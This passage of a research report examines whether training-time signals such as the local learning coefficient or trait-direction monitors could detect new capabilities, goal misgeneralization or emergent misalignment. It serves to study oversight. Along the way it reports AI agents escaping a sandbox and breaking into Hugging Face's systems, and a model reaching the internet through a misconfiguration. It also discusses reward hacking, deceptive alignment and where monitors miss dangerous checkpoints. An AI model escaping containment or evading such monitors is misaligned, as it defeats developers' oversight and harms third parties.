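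In theory, the LLC also captures what curvature misses, but Ji and colleagues found that this part typically made up only about 0.03% of the estimate at s = 10,000, as long as they kept the network's predictions nearly unchanged. It may still matter in the theory's limit, where the tolerance shrinks to zero, but no sampler has come close to that limit in a network this large.

### How far the sampler wanders

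Ji and colleagues counted a sample as near the trained network if its predictions stayed within 0.02 nats of the original, its loss within 0.1 and its accuracy within two percentage points. They then ran the usual sampler, plain SGLD, on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains each.

| Settings | Typical distance moved, in multiples of a weight's typical size | Chains that ended within the limits | Loss of the final model after sampling (1.38 before) |
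|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak spring, used for their survey of all checkpoints | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard spring, small steps | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard spring, larger steps | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Extremely stiff spring | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so with the weak spring the sampled model was barely better than guessing. With the standard spring and small steps, the loss fell because the sampler was in effect training the model on the brackets in the test batch. Most of the resulting LLC estimates were negative.

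Only the extremely stiff spring kept the chains close to the checkpoint. With a spring that stiff, the loss barely affected where the chains went, so the samples reflected the spring rather than the network. Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning this kind of chain can't solve the problem. For most of their measurements, they replaced the chains with random nudges of a chosen size and checked that each one stayed within the limits.

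When the sampler wanders this far, the LLC can become an inverted copy of the loss. In the survey with the weak spring, the whole-model estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the inverted loss. If the sampler always damages the network to about the same degree, the loss after sampling is roughly constant, and subtracting the checkpoint's loss from a constant gives the inverted loss curve. The correlation was much weaker after step 2,000, and the estimates for single components contained information that the loss did not. But a developer who sees a whole model's LLC rise as its loss falls should first check that the LLC isn't just the loss inverted.

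These results don't apply directly to Urdshals and colleagues, who used a stiffer spring and an adaptive sampler. But the rise in loss implied by their estimates suggests that their samples also left the region where the model works normally. Their smooth curves, too, could partly be inverted loss curves, which someone could test by plotting the estimates against the loss.

In early 2025, Timaeus said that scaling its methods to billions of parameters had removed "our main concerns around tractability". It meant that memory, the number of samples and the choice of settings no longer prevented estimates on large models. The Pythia estimates took little compute, which supports the claim. Ji and colleagues found a different problem. A sampler can use little compute and give the same answer each time while measuring a network that no longer resembles the one the developer trained.

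### Does the geometry follow the circuit?

Using measurements that did stay close to the checkpoint, Ji and colleagues tested whether a component's geometry changes when its role does. They measured the role by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They then correlated changes in this effect between successive checkpoints with changes in the component's Fisher trace, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Across the 144 components, the median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of the correlations were positive.

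Most of this agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. The correlation was still 0.50 when each component's Fisher trace was compared with the typical effect across all components instead of its own effect. Correlations were also nearly as high for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.49) as for the 26 inside it (0.56). A monitor based on the Fisher trace might therefore show that components in general were becoming more or less important for bracket matching, but it would be poor at showing which ones.

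The count of constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure, was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own effect and at only 0.13 with the general trend. Within the bracket circuit, however, the correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by growing stronger along directions that are already constrained. In the example with two directions, raising the steeper curvature from 10 to 40 would almost quadruple the Fisher trace, but at s = 1,000 it would change the count by less than 0.0001. The count is least sensitive to the growth of an existing circuit, one of the changes developers would most want to see.

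One quantity did follow each component closely. It measures how much the predictions change when the component's output becomes very slightly stronger or weaker, and its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removal. This is not very surprising, since slightly weakening an output is a mild version of removing it. The quantity could be a useful monitor, but it isn't an LLC, and someone has to choose a task to measure it on.

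The Fisher trace of most components rose late in training. Ji and colleagues mixed parameters from different checkpoints and found that the rise came mainly from changes in earlier layers. Changes in the components' own weights would, if anything, have lowered it. An alarm on one head could therefore be caused by a change elsewhere in the network.

The eight heads in the first layer also substitute for one another, so removing any one has little effect, but removing all eight has a large one. The sum of their separate Fisher traces had almost no correlation (0.03) with changes in the effect of removing all eight. A developer who measured heads one at a time could miss a capability that several heads share. Measuring pairs of components together helped only slightly.

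The choice of units can even reverse the direction of a curve. Ji and colleagues scaled their nudges to the typical size of each group of weights, which changes during training. When they used the sizes from the final checkpoint, the Fisher trace of the feed-forward block in the third layer fell from 2.80 at the start of training to 0.51 at the end. When they used the sizes at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.13 to 0.51. They prefer the final sizes because a given nudge then changes the weights by the same amount throughout training. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't have the final checkpoint and would have to choose another reference.

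### From synthetic brackets to human text

All of those comparisons over training used synthetic strings of brackets. For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also used brackets in natural text. On the synthetic strings, the ranking of the 144 components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removing them. On natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. At the temperature used for this test, the LLC estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, so this is a result about curvature.

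The drop in correlation on natural text may overstate the problem. The researchers had only 177 natural-text positions to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and noisy measurements lower a correlation. The drop also depends on the units used for the size of the nudges. When every weight got nudges of the same absolute size, the correlation was 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. That drop is smaller, but the natural-text result is hard to rely on if a technical choice can move it from 0.16 to 0.56. The researchers also identified the circuit only on synthetic strings, so the model may use other components to handle brackets in real code and prose.

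Ji and colleagues tested one model on one task, which it learned gradually and incompletely. At the end of training it chose the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time, though most of its mistakes were opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. Their comparison shows how well geometry follows a slowly improving skill, but not whether the geometry of a billion-parameter model would change sharply when the model suddenly gains a capability, or change beforehand.

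## Could such a signal reveal a shift in goals?

One experiment, with a simulated mouse in a small grid, suggests that the LLC can sometimes reveal a change of goal that the training score does not, though the signal was noisy. In language models, researchers have found internal signals that accompany a shift towards harmful behaviour, but the best-tested one usually appears at the same time as the behaviour. Nobody appears to have measured the LLC during such a shift.

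### Why goals are harder to watch than skills

A new skill lowers the loss on the examples that need it, even if the improvement isn't visible in the average, but a goal shift may not lower the loss on any example. Suppose a mouse is trained in a grid where the cheese is always in the top-left corner. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner earn the same reward in every training episode, so if training turned one into the other, neither the loss nor the reward would change. The difference would show only if the cheese were moved and the mouse still went to the corner. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization.

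Moving the cheese is an easy test to think of, but the equivalent for a language model is harder to find. An assistant that tries to help people and one that tries to please its raters will give the same answers wherever the raters judge well. To tell them apart, a developer needs a test in which helping and pleasing conflict, and the model has to behave in that test as it would in use.

### Replacing loss with regret

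In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to make the rewarded actions more likely. It has no correct answers to compare its outputs with, so the theory behind the LLC needed some adapting.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) kept the definition of the LLC but replaced the loss with regret. Regret is the highest average reward that any setting of the network could earn, minus the average reward that the current setting earns.

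In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour also determines which data it sees. The researchers correct for this by weighting each episode. If a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would produce a recorded episode twice as often as the policy that generated it, the episode counts twice in estimating the new policy's regret. With this correction, they prove a version of Watanabe's formula:

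F ≈ nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes, G is the regret at a solution and λ is its LLC. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds in a deterministic environment, but in a random one a lucky outcome can violate it. Like the original, the formula describes a Bayesian learner, and its exact relation to ordinary training is still unknown.

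The formula suggests why an agent might keep the wrong goal. If the policy the designer wants has an LLC 200 higher than a simpler, unwanted one and earns 0.01 more per episode, the Bayesian learner prefers the unwanted policy until it has seen about 250,000 episodes. If the advantage is only 0.001, it switches after about 3 million. If the two policies earn the same, as in the grid where the cheese is always in the corner, the learner keeps preferring the simpler one however long it trains.

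An agent that already had the right goal could also drift to a simpler policy with equal regret, and its LLC would fall. The regression transformer did something similar when it became worse at unusual inputs while its loss barely changed. Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to reward hacking, where a model of human preferences may learn to favor longer answers because that is simpler than judging quality. They also speculate that acquiring resources could be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for every task. They did not test either idea.

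### A mouse that changes its goal

The experiment used a grid of 11 by 11 open cells, with a mouse in one and cheese in another. The mouse moved one cell at a time and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, reduced by 2% for each step after the first. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, a type often used for images. The mouse and cheese had only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

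The regret fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. Elliott and colleagues labelled each checkpoint by how close its policy was to one of several idealised policies, then estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) in 25 runs that differed only in their random seeds.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 28 | 6 |
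| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

When the cheese is placed at random, the mouse in the middle stage misses it in about 71% of arrangements because it isn't on the way to the corner. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have competently pursued the wrong goal. Small changes to the training settings could remove this stage. With a penalty of 1% per step instead of 2%, and the cheese placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes, every mouse went directly from random moves to seeking the cheese.

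At each switch, the regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply. The overall size of the weights rose steadily, so it can't explain the jumps in the LLC.

However, the sampler strayed far from the trained networks. It used an nβ of 1,000, so an LLC of 329 means the sampled mice had an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained one, when the most a mouse can earn is 1. The LLC could therefore be little more than an inverted copy of the regret, as it was of the loss in Pythia-1B. Elliott and colleagues checked this by comparing how much the LLC changed per unit of regret at the two switches. Across 23 runs, these rates differed by more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out a straight-line relation between the LLC and regret, but a curved one is still possible.

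The last stage gives better evidence that the LLC contains information of its own. In all 25 runs, the LLC drifted downwards during this stage while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The researchers think the network was settling into a simpler form of the same policy. But a developer who treated every movement of the LLC as a possible goal shift would have had a false alarm in every run.

### Measuring where both goals earn the same

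In these results the regret changed whenever the goal did, so a developer would not have needed the LLC to detect the shift. Elliott and colleagues also ran a test in which the regret could not reveal a shift. They took mice trained on the mixture of cheese positions and estimated the LLC using only arrangements with the cheese in the corner, where a mouse that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese both have zero regret. The LLC estimate still frequently spiked, or its slope changed suddenly, when the mouse switched from one goal to the other.

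This is possible because the LLC depends on the regret of nearby parameter settings as well as the network's own. Two networks can perform perfectly on the same arrangements even if small changes to the parameters harm one more than the other. A mouse that seeks cheese has to work out where the cheese is, while a mouse that seeks the corner can ignore it. That difference in computation may affect the LLC even when both mice take equally short paths.

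This is the most direct evidence that the LLC could help to detect a goal shift, but it is limited. The researchers report that the signal appeared "frequently", but they don't count the switches it missed or the spikes at other times. They could also see on their graphs where each switch happened. Within each stage, the estimates varied much more than in the main experiment, both during a run and between seeds. The LLC could therefore suggest that the policy had changed, but it would be a poor guide to which goal the mouse had at a given checkpoint.

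Training also rewarded the switch, because some of the data placed the cheese elsewhere and mice that sought it there earned more. A developer watching the regret on the full training mixture would have seen it drop. In the case that developers worry about, nothing in the training data separates the two goals. A grid mouse trained only with the cheese in the corner learns to seek the corner and keeps doing so, which leaves no switch for a monitor to detect. To show that the LLC can detect a shift that regret does not reveal, researchers would need an agent whose goal changed while its regret on all its training data stayed the same.

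### Abrupt turns in language models

Language models can acquire bad behaviour from narrow training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Whether such a model has new goals or is imitating a bad character is debatable, but it now acts towards different ends. The change happens during training that researchers can repeat cheaply.

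Turner and colleagues (2025) built a simple version of the effect using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Their smallest adapter could push the model's internal activity in only one direction. They reported a sharp transition between good and bad behaviour, and tracked how the adapter's direction changed during fine-tuning.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *An Emergent Mirage* with a 14-billion-parameter model and a dataset of risky financial advice. To detect a turn at each step, they took the adapter's values five steps before and five steps after, subtracted the values at that step from both, and scored the angle between the two differences. If the adapter is moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the score is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal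 gives +1.

They reproduced the misbehaviour and saw a spike in the score at around step 200, but the spike did not match the change in behaviour. When they alternated between risky and safe advice, the spike did not recur in the later rounds, and the score rose and fell throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse. Their comparison is flawed, though, because the spike came from the one-direction adapter and the behaviour came from a larger one. This weakens the case against Turner and colleagues' signal, but a signal that appears in one round and not in the next would still be hard to use as an alarm.

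The size of the gradient is another possible signal. Within a round of training, Rao and colleagues saw only one clear spike, at around step 200, which they call spurious. The gradient also grows after harmless changes in the training data. It spiked when they switched from risky to safe advice, as well as when they switched back. A peak early in fine-tuning could therefore mean only that the data is unfamiliar to the model, and researchers would need to compare it with harmless fine-tuning runs to find out.

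Some of the abruptness may come from how researchers score the behaviour. Rao and colleagues asked another language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 and counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. If typical scores slid from 35 to 25, the count would jump. Converting a model's internal scores into probabilities can have a similar effect. If a model's preference for one word over another moves steadily from −5 to +5 on the internal scale, the probability of choosing that word over the other rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and nearly half of the increase comes in the middle fifth of that change.

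*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) reports jumps of this kind in models fine-tuned to choose between near-synonyms such as "shame" and "guilt". The jumps still occurred when the parameters that represent the words were frozen, so a sudden rearrangement of those representations could not have caused them. The paper attributes the jumps to the conversion into probabilities. This result is a reason to check a sudden rise in misalignment against a continuous measure, but the study covered only ten sentences, and none involved harmful behaviour.

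### A monitor that knows what to look for

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports the most thorough test of an internal signal for emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. To find the direction for honesty, for example, they instructed the model to be honest in some cases and dishonest in others, and took the difference in average activity between the two.

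Every ten steps during fine-tuning, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the model's activity had moved along the seven directions. A statistical model fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%.

The monitor worked well on types of training data it had not seen. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor that used the training loss missed 102 of the dangerous ones. The researchers fine-tuned the models on safe advice about extreme sports and on dangerous advice in answer to the same prompts. In one model, the safe advice moved the activity 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, but the monitor's prediction of misbehaviour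 was only 21% as high, so the monitor was responding to more than how far the activity moved.

The signal usually gave no advance warning. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they might still have been useful to a developer. But the movement was quick. It built up over about 60 steps with adapters, and when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters, it was complete within ten steps, before the second measurement.

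The monitor also had to be fitted to the kind of model and training in use. The version fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of one 14-billion-parameter model, but refitting it on that model's own runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%. Refitting did not solve the problem for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. The researchers did not test deliberately hidden behaviour.

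An LLC monitor would need much more compute. Urdshals and colleagues needed 3.5 GPU-hours for one estimate on a model this size, so measuring all 13 checkpoints of one of these short runs would take about 45 GPU-hours, probably far more than the fine-tuning. Sampling only the adapter's parameters would save memory, but each step would still need a calculation through the whole model.

### Would a change of goal change the geometry?

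The argument for using the LLC is that it responds to a model's computation, which is distinct from its behaviour. Nobody can test a model on every input, and some tests could be dangerous because the model might respond by doing harm. Researchers at Timaeus therefore proposed comparing models by a property of their geometry, which would not require seeing the bad behaviour. A developer can also measure the LLC separately on chosen kinds of data, such as conversations about money and conversations about the model's own supervision.

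The main objection is that a goal can change without any change in the geometry of the loss. Suppose a mouse feels a pull of strength a towards the corner and b towards the cheese. When the cheese is in the corner, the pulls point the same way and only their sum matters, so the loss might be (a + b − 1)². Every setting with a + b = 1 has zero loss and an LLC of 1/2. The mouse can therefore shift from seeking only cheese (a = 0, b = 1) to seeking only the corner (a = 1, b = 0) while the loss and the LLC stay the same.

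Moving the cheese would reveal the difference, but the mouse's behaviour would also show it, so the developer would not need the LLC. The LLC also can't show whether a parameter that matters only on inputs missing from the data makes the model behave well or badly on those inputs. The parameter doesn't affect the loss on the data, so it adds nothing to the LLC in either case.

The LLC is therefore useful in a middle case, where the new goal changes how the model computes its ordinary behaviour. The grid experiment was apparently such a case. The researchers measured the LLC on data where the two goals agreed and still saw signs of the switch, which partly answers the objection that a developer must already know which data would expose the goal. But that network had to learn to locate the cheese before it could seek it. A large language model already has most of the abilities that a bad goal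 would require, and might only need to connect them differently.

Emergent misalignment suggests that the change can be small. Rao and colleagues reproduced it with an adapter that acts along a single direction in a 14-billion-parameter model. In the trait-monitoring study, one combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning moved the models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations are the same across several fine-tuned models.

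The potential for misbehaviour also seems to exist before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well-aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This predicts on which questions a model will go wrong rather than when, but a developer could do it without watching the run.

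These findings suggest that broad behaviours need not form through many scattered changes, at least when someone fine-tunes a finished model. A concentrated change is easier to detect if one looks in the right place. But when the LLC is estimated over a whole model, sampling error could easily hide a change in one direction.

The trait study shows how much it helps to know what to look for. When the researchers replaced their seven directions with seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%. With random directions it missed 43.9%. The LLC is attractive because it doesn't need a list of feared traits, but this evidence suggests a general-purpose signal would start at a large disadvantage. It might still find misbehaviour that nobody had listed, but no published experiment has tested this.

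## What would a developer need in order to act on such a warning?

A developer would need frequent checkpoints, a measurement that finishes before the change does, people who can work out what an alarm means, and a response planned in advance. Some of this exists, since OpenAI already interrupts training when its monitors detect a model misbehaving. It is harder to find out how often an alarm would be wrong, because a company trains each frontier model once and has no matching runs in which the capability could not appear.

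### Time to measure and time to think

Howe's alarm came about 84% of the way to the event. If the same proportion held for a 100-day frontier run, which nobody has tested, the alarm for a capability due on day 50 would come on day 42, leaving eight days to respond. For a capability due on day 2, the developer would have seven or eight hours, and could miss the alarm if it saved only one checkpoint a day.

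Checkpoints therefore need to be closest together early in the run. If each gap were 5% of the time elapsed, about 140 checkpoints would cover the period from the first few hours to day 100. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, those checkpoints would take up about 280 terabytes, which is not much storage for a company that can train such a model. But the gaps near the end would be about five days long, and a fast change could start and finish within one.

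A large cluster could estimate the whole model's LLC in minutes, but working out what an alarm means could take much longer. Howe's alarm concerns one known capability, so the developer knows which test to run. But if the LLC curve changes direction, the developer knows only that the shape of the loss around the current parameters has changed.

As a first step, which would take little compute, a developer could run the checkpoints from before and after the alarm on the same 10 million tokens of unseen text, then list the tokens whose loss changed most. An ability that matters for one token in ten thousand would affect about 1,000 of these 10 million, and many would be near the top of the list even if the average loss had hardly moved. Someone reading the passages containing these tokens might recognise what they have in common. This would fail if the text never required the ability, or if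 a goal shift left the model's predictions on ordinary text unchanged.

The developer also has to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. Testing the checkpoint is the mildest response, because training can continue in the meantime. Pausing prevents further change but holds up the run. Rolling back means training again from an earlier checkpoint, which probably only delays the change unless the developer alters something. When Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model five times from different random seeds, its first four stages appeared in every run.

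### What developers do now

Companies' safety policies typically call for capability tests during training and before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of risk (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and requires safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in one of them. These tests look for capabilities that people have already identified.

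A developer would also need tests that are close enough together to catch the change. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses an earlier version of the framework, notes that in-context learning emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less, so tests should be closer together than that. Even a developer who tested at every doubling of compute would run no tests between the halfway point of a run and its end.

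OpenAI has published the most detail about what it does during training. In July 2026, AI agents running on its models escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its monitoring of reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its stronger models are trained or evaluated with tools, detectors called activation classifiers now examine the models' internal activity on every token they produce. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

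OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a top-priority alert within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, so compute requirements alone would probably not stop a company from estimating the LLC of a whole model at regular intervals.

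This machinery has already worked at least once. In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company can now stop models in its research systems from producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

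OpenAI also replayed the July incident through the new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A developer could test the LLC in a similar way by estimating it at the saved checkpoints of a finished frontier run. The test would still be retrospective, but it would use a model of the right size.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wants this documentation eventually to become a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the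 training team has to answer. The senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments on the training process to find the cause.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers this far better than current practice but doubts that it would make a sufficient safety case for a much more advanced system. The guidelines are also narrower than the research on developmental stages. They cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they require nothing during pretraining, the earlier phase on ordinary text in which induction heads form.

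InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses agreed capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, as a measure of overall capability, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so it smooths over abrupt changes just as the loss does. If a new ability lowered the average loss from 1.5 to 1.4996, perplexity would fall only from 4.482 to 4.480, and the other evaluations would have to detect the ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

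No developer appears to have said publicly that it estimates the LLC during a live run. OpenAI's activation classifiers provide an internal signal, but they examine what the model is doing at the moment, not how the network has changed since an earlier checkpoint. The closest public sign of a developer going further is in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them is Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Monitoring training runs is a main objective of their work.

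### One run to learn from

Howe calibrated the forecast interval on 15 networks with identical settings, but a company training a frontier model has one run. It could calibrate an alarm on smaller trial runs or on its previous model, but would then have to assume that the calibration carries over. Howe's evidence that it does covers only small changes, such as widening the networks from 256 to 320 units in the first blind test. In the grokking experiments, alarm thresholds fitted to arithmetic failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa.

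Howe advises rechecking an alarm after any change to the training recipe that might alter the timing of events. Companies usually change the recipe between frontier models, so they would have to repeat the check each time.

With a single run, a developer also can't learn much from the outcome. Suppose an alarm goes off, the developer rolls back and removes some of the data, and the capability never appears. Either the response worked or the alarm was false, and the developer could find out which only by continuing the original run as well. That would double the cost and might produce the capability the developer wanted to avoid.

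The other gap is the lack of blocked runs, meaning training runs in which the capability cannot develop. Howe argues that companies could in principle make them at any scale, and calls a library of them "the single most actionable transfer" of the work to frontier models. No public suite of checkpoints includes such a library.

A company might, for example, train a modest model on text without any computer code and save the signals it wants to monitor at every checkpoint. Anyone with a new alarm for hacking skills could then check that it does not go off on these records. The same run would work for many other skills that depend on code, so the library would not need separate runs for each.

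But removing the code changes much else about training. An alarm might not go off in the filtered run because the data is simpler, and then go off in the full run for some unrelated reason. Howe's trap language dealt with this problem for induction by making the precursor useful even when the capability could not form. To build a trap for hacking, a developer would need to know which internal structures hacking depends on and what else those structures are useful for. Filtering may also fail to block a capability if a model can piece it together from text that looks unrelated.

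A library would be less useful for testing the LLC, because an LLC alarm isn't tied to a particular capability. A model that never sees code still learns thousands of other things, and any of them could change the LLC. The alarm would be false only if nothing important had changed, and researchers can't ensure that by blocking one skill. They would have to search the network after each alarm, and finding nothing would prove little. The last stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, for example, remains unexplained.

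### Ten false alarms in a quiet run

Suppose a developer monitors 200 skills with one alarm for each, and none of the skills appears during the run. If each alarm still has a 5% chance of going off, the developer would expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms, and usually between 4 and 16 if the alarms are independent.

| False-alarm rate for each skill, per run | Expected false alarms among 200 skills | Chance of at least one | Blocked runs without an alarm needed to show that the rate is lower |
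|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 2,995 |

The last column shows how many clean runs are needed to rule out the rate in the first column with 95% confidence. Howe's 33 clean runs are too few even for the first row. If each blocked run took a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, 59 of them would take about 6%, which would be feasible for a large company. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about three times the compute of the frontier run.

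The rates in the table apply to a whole run. If the 5% applied to each check, 100 checks on each of 200 skills would give an average of 1,000 false alarms. In practice, false alarms would probably not be independent. A change in the learning rate could affect many of the signals at once, so the developer might get no false alarms for two months and then a dozen in a day.

If five of the 200 skills do appear and the monitor catches four, the other 195 will still produce about 10 false alarms, so about 4 of the 14 alarms will be real. That rate is acceptable if each alarm only prompts a test, but too low if each one pauses the run. When a security alert goes off, staff can usually look at a record of what the agent did and decide whether it broke out. Nobody could show within 30 minutes that an unexplained movement in the LLC was harmless, so under OpenAI's rule for security alerts, every such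 alarm would stop the run. If each took two days to investigate, ten of them would add 20 days to a 100-day run.

### What a signal could add to ordinary tests

Thorough tests of dangerous capabilities take time and specialist staff, so a developer can't run them all at every checkpoint. An internal signal could help the developer choose which checkpoints to test. A fair evaluation of the signal would compare this approach with spending the same effort on tests at regular intervals.

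Suppose the developer tests every ten days in a 100-day run. If a capability appears at a random moment, the next test comes five days later on average. If the signal raised ten false alarms, each prompting an extra test, the average delay for any capability it missed would fall to about 3.7 days, because some of the extra tests would happen to come soon after the capability appeared. But the developer could have run the same 20 tests at regular five-day intervals, with an average delay of 2.5 days. The signal is therefore worth having only if it catches at least a third or so of the capabilities as they appear.

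If an alarm comes well before the event, a test run immediately would find nothing, so the developer would have to wait for the forecast window. For an alarm on day 42, Howe's window runs from about day 47 to day 57, so several tests would probably be necessary.

Internal signals might also be useful when a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this awareness in relation to its fixed tests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it is being trained or watched. When the LLC is estimated on ordinary text, the model has no test to recognise. But if the estimate indicated a change, the developer would still have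 to find out what it was, usually through behavioural tests.

Developers can't write tests for failures they haven't imagined, which is the strongest reason to want a general signal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

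People found those problems by using the model, so they had to wait until it was good enough to use. An internal signal might prompt a search earlier, during training. In the nearest example so far, Wang and colleagues used the LLC to find a previously unknown circuit, but they did so in a two-layer model after its training had finished.
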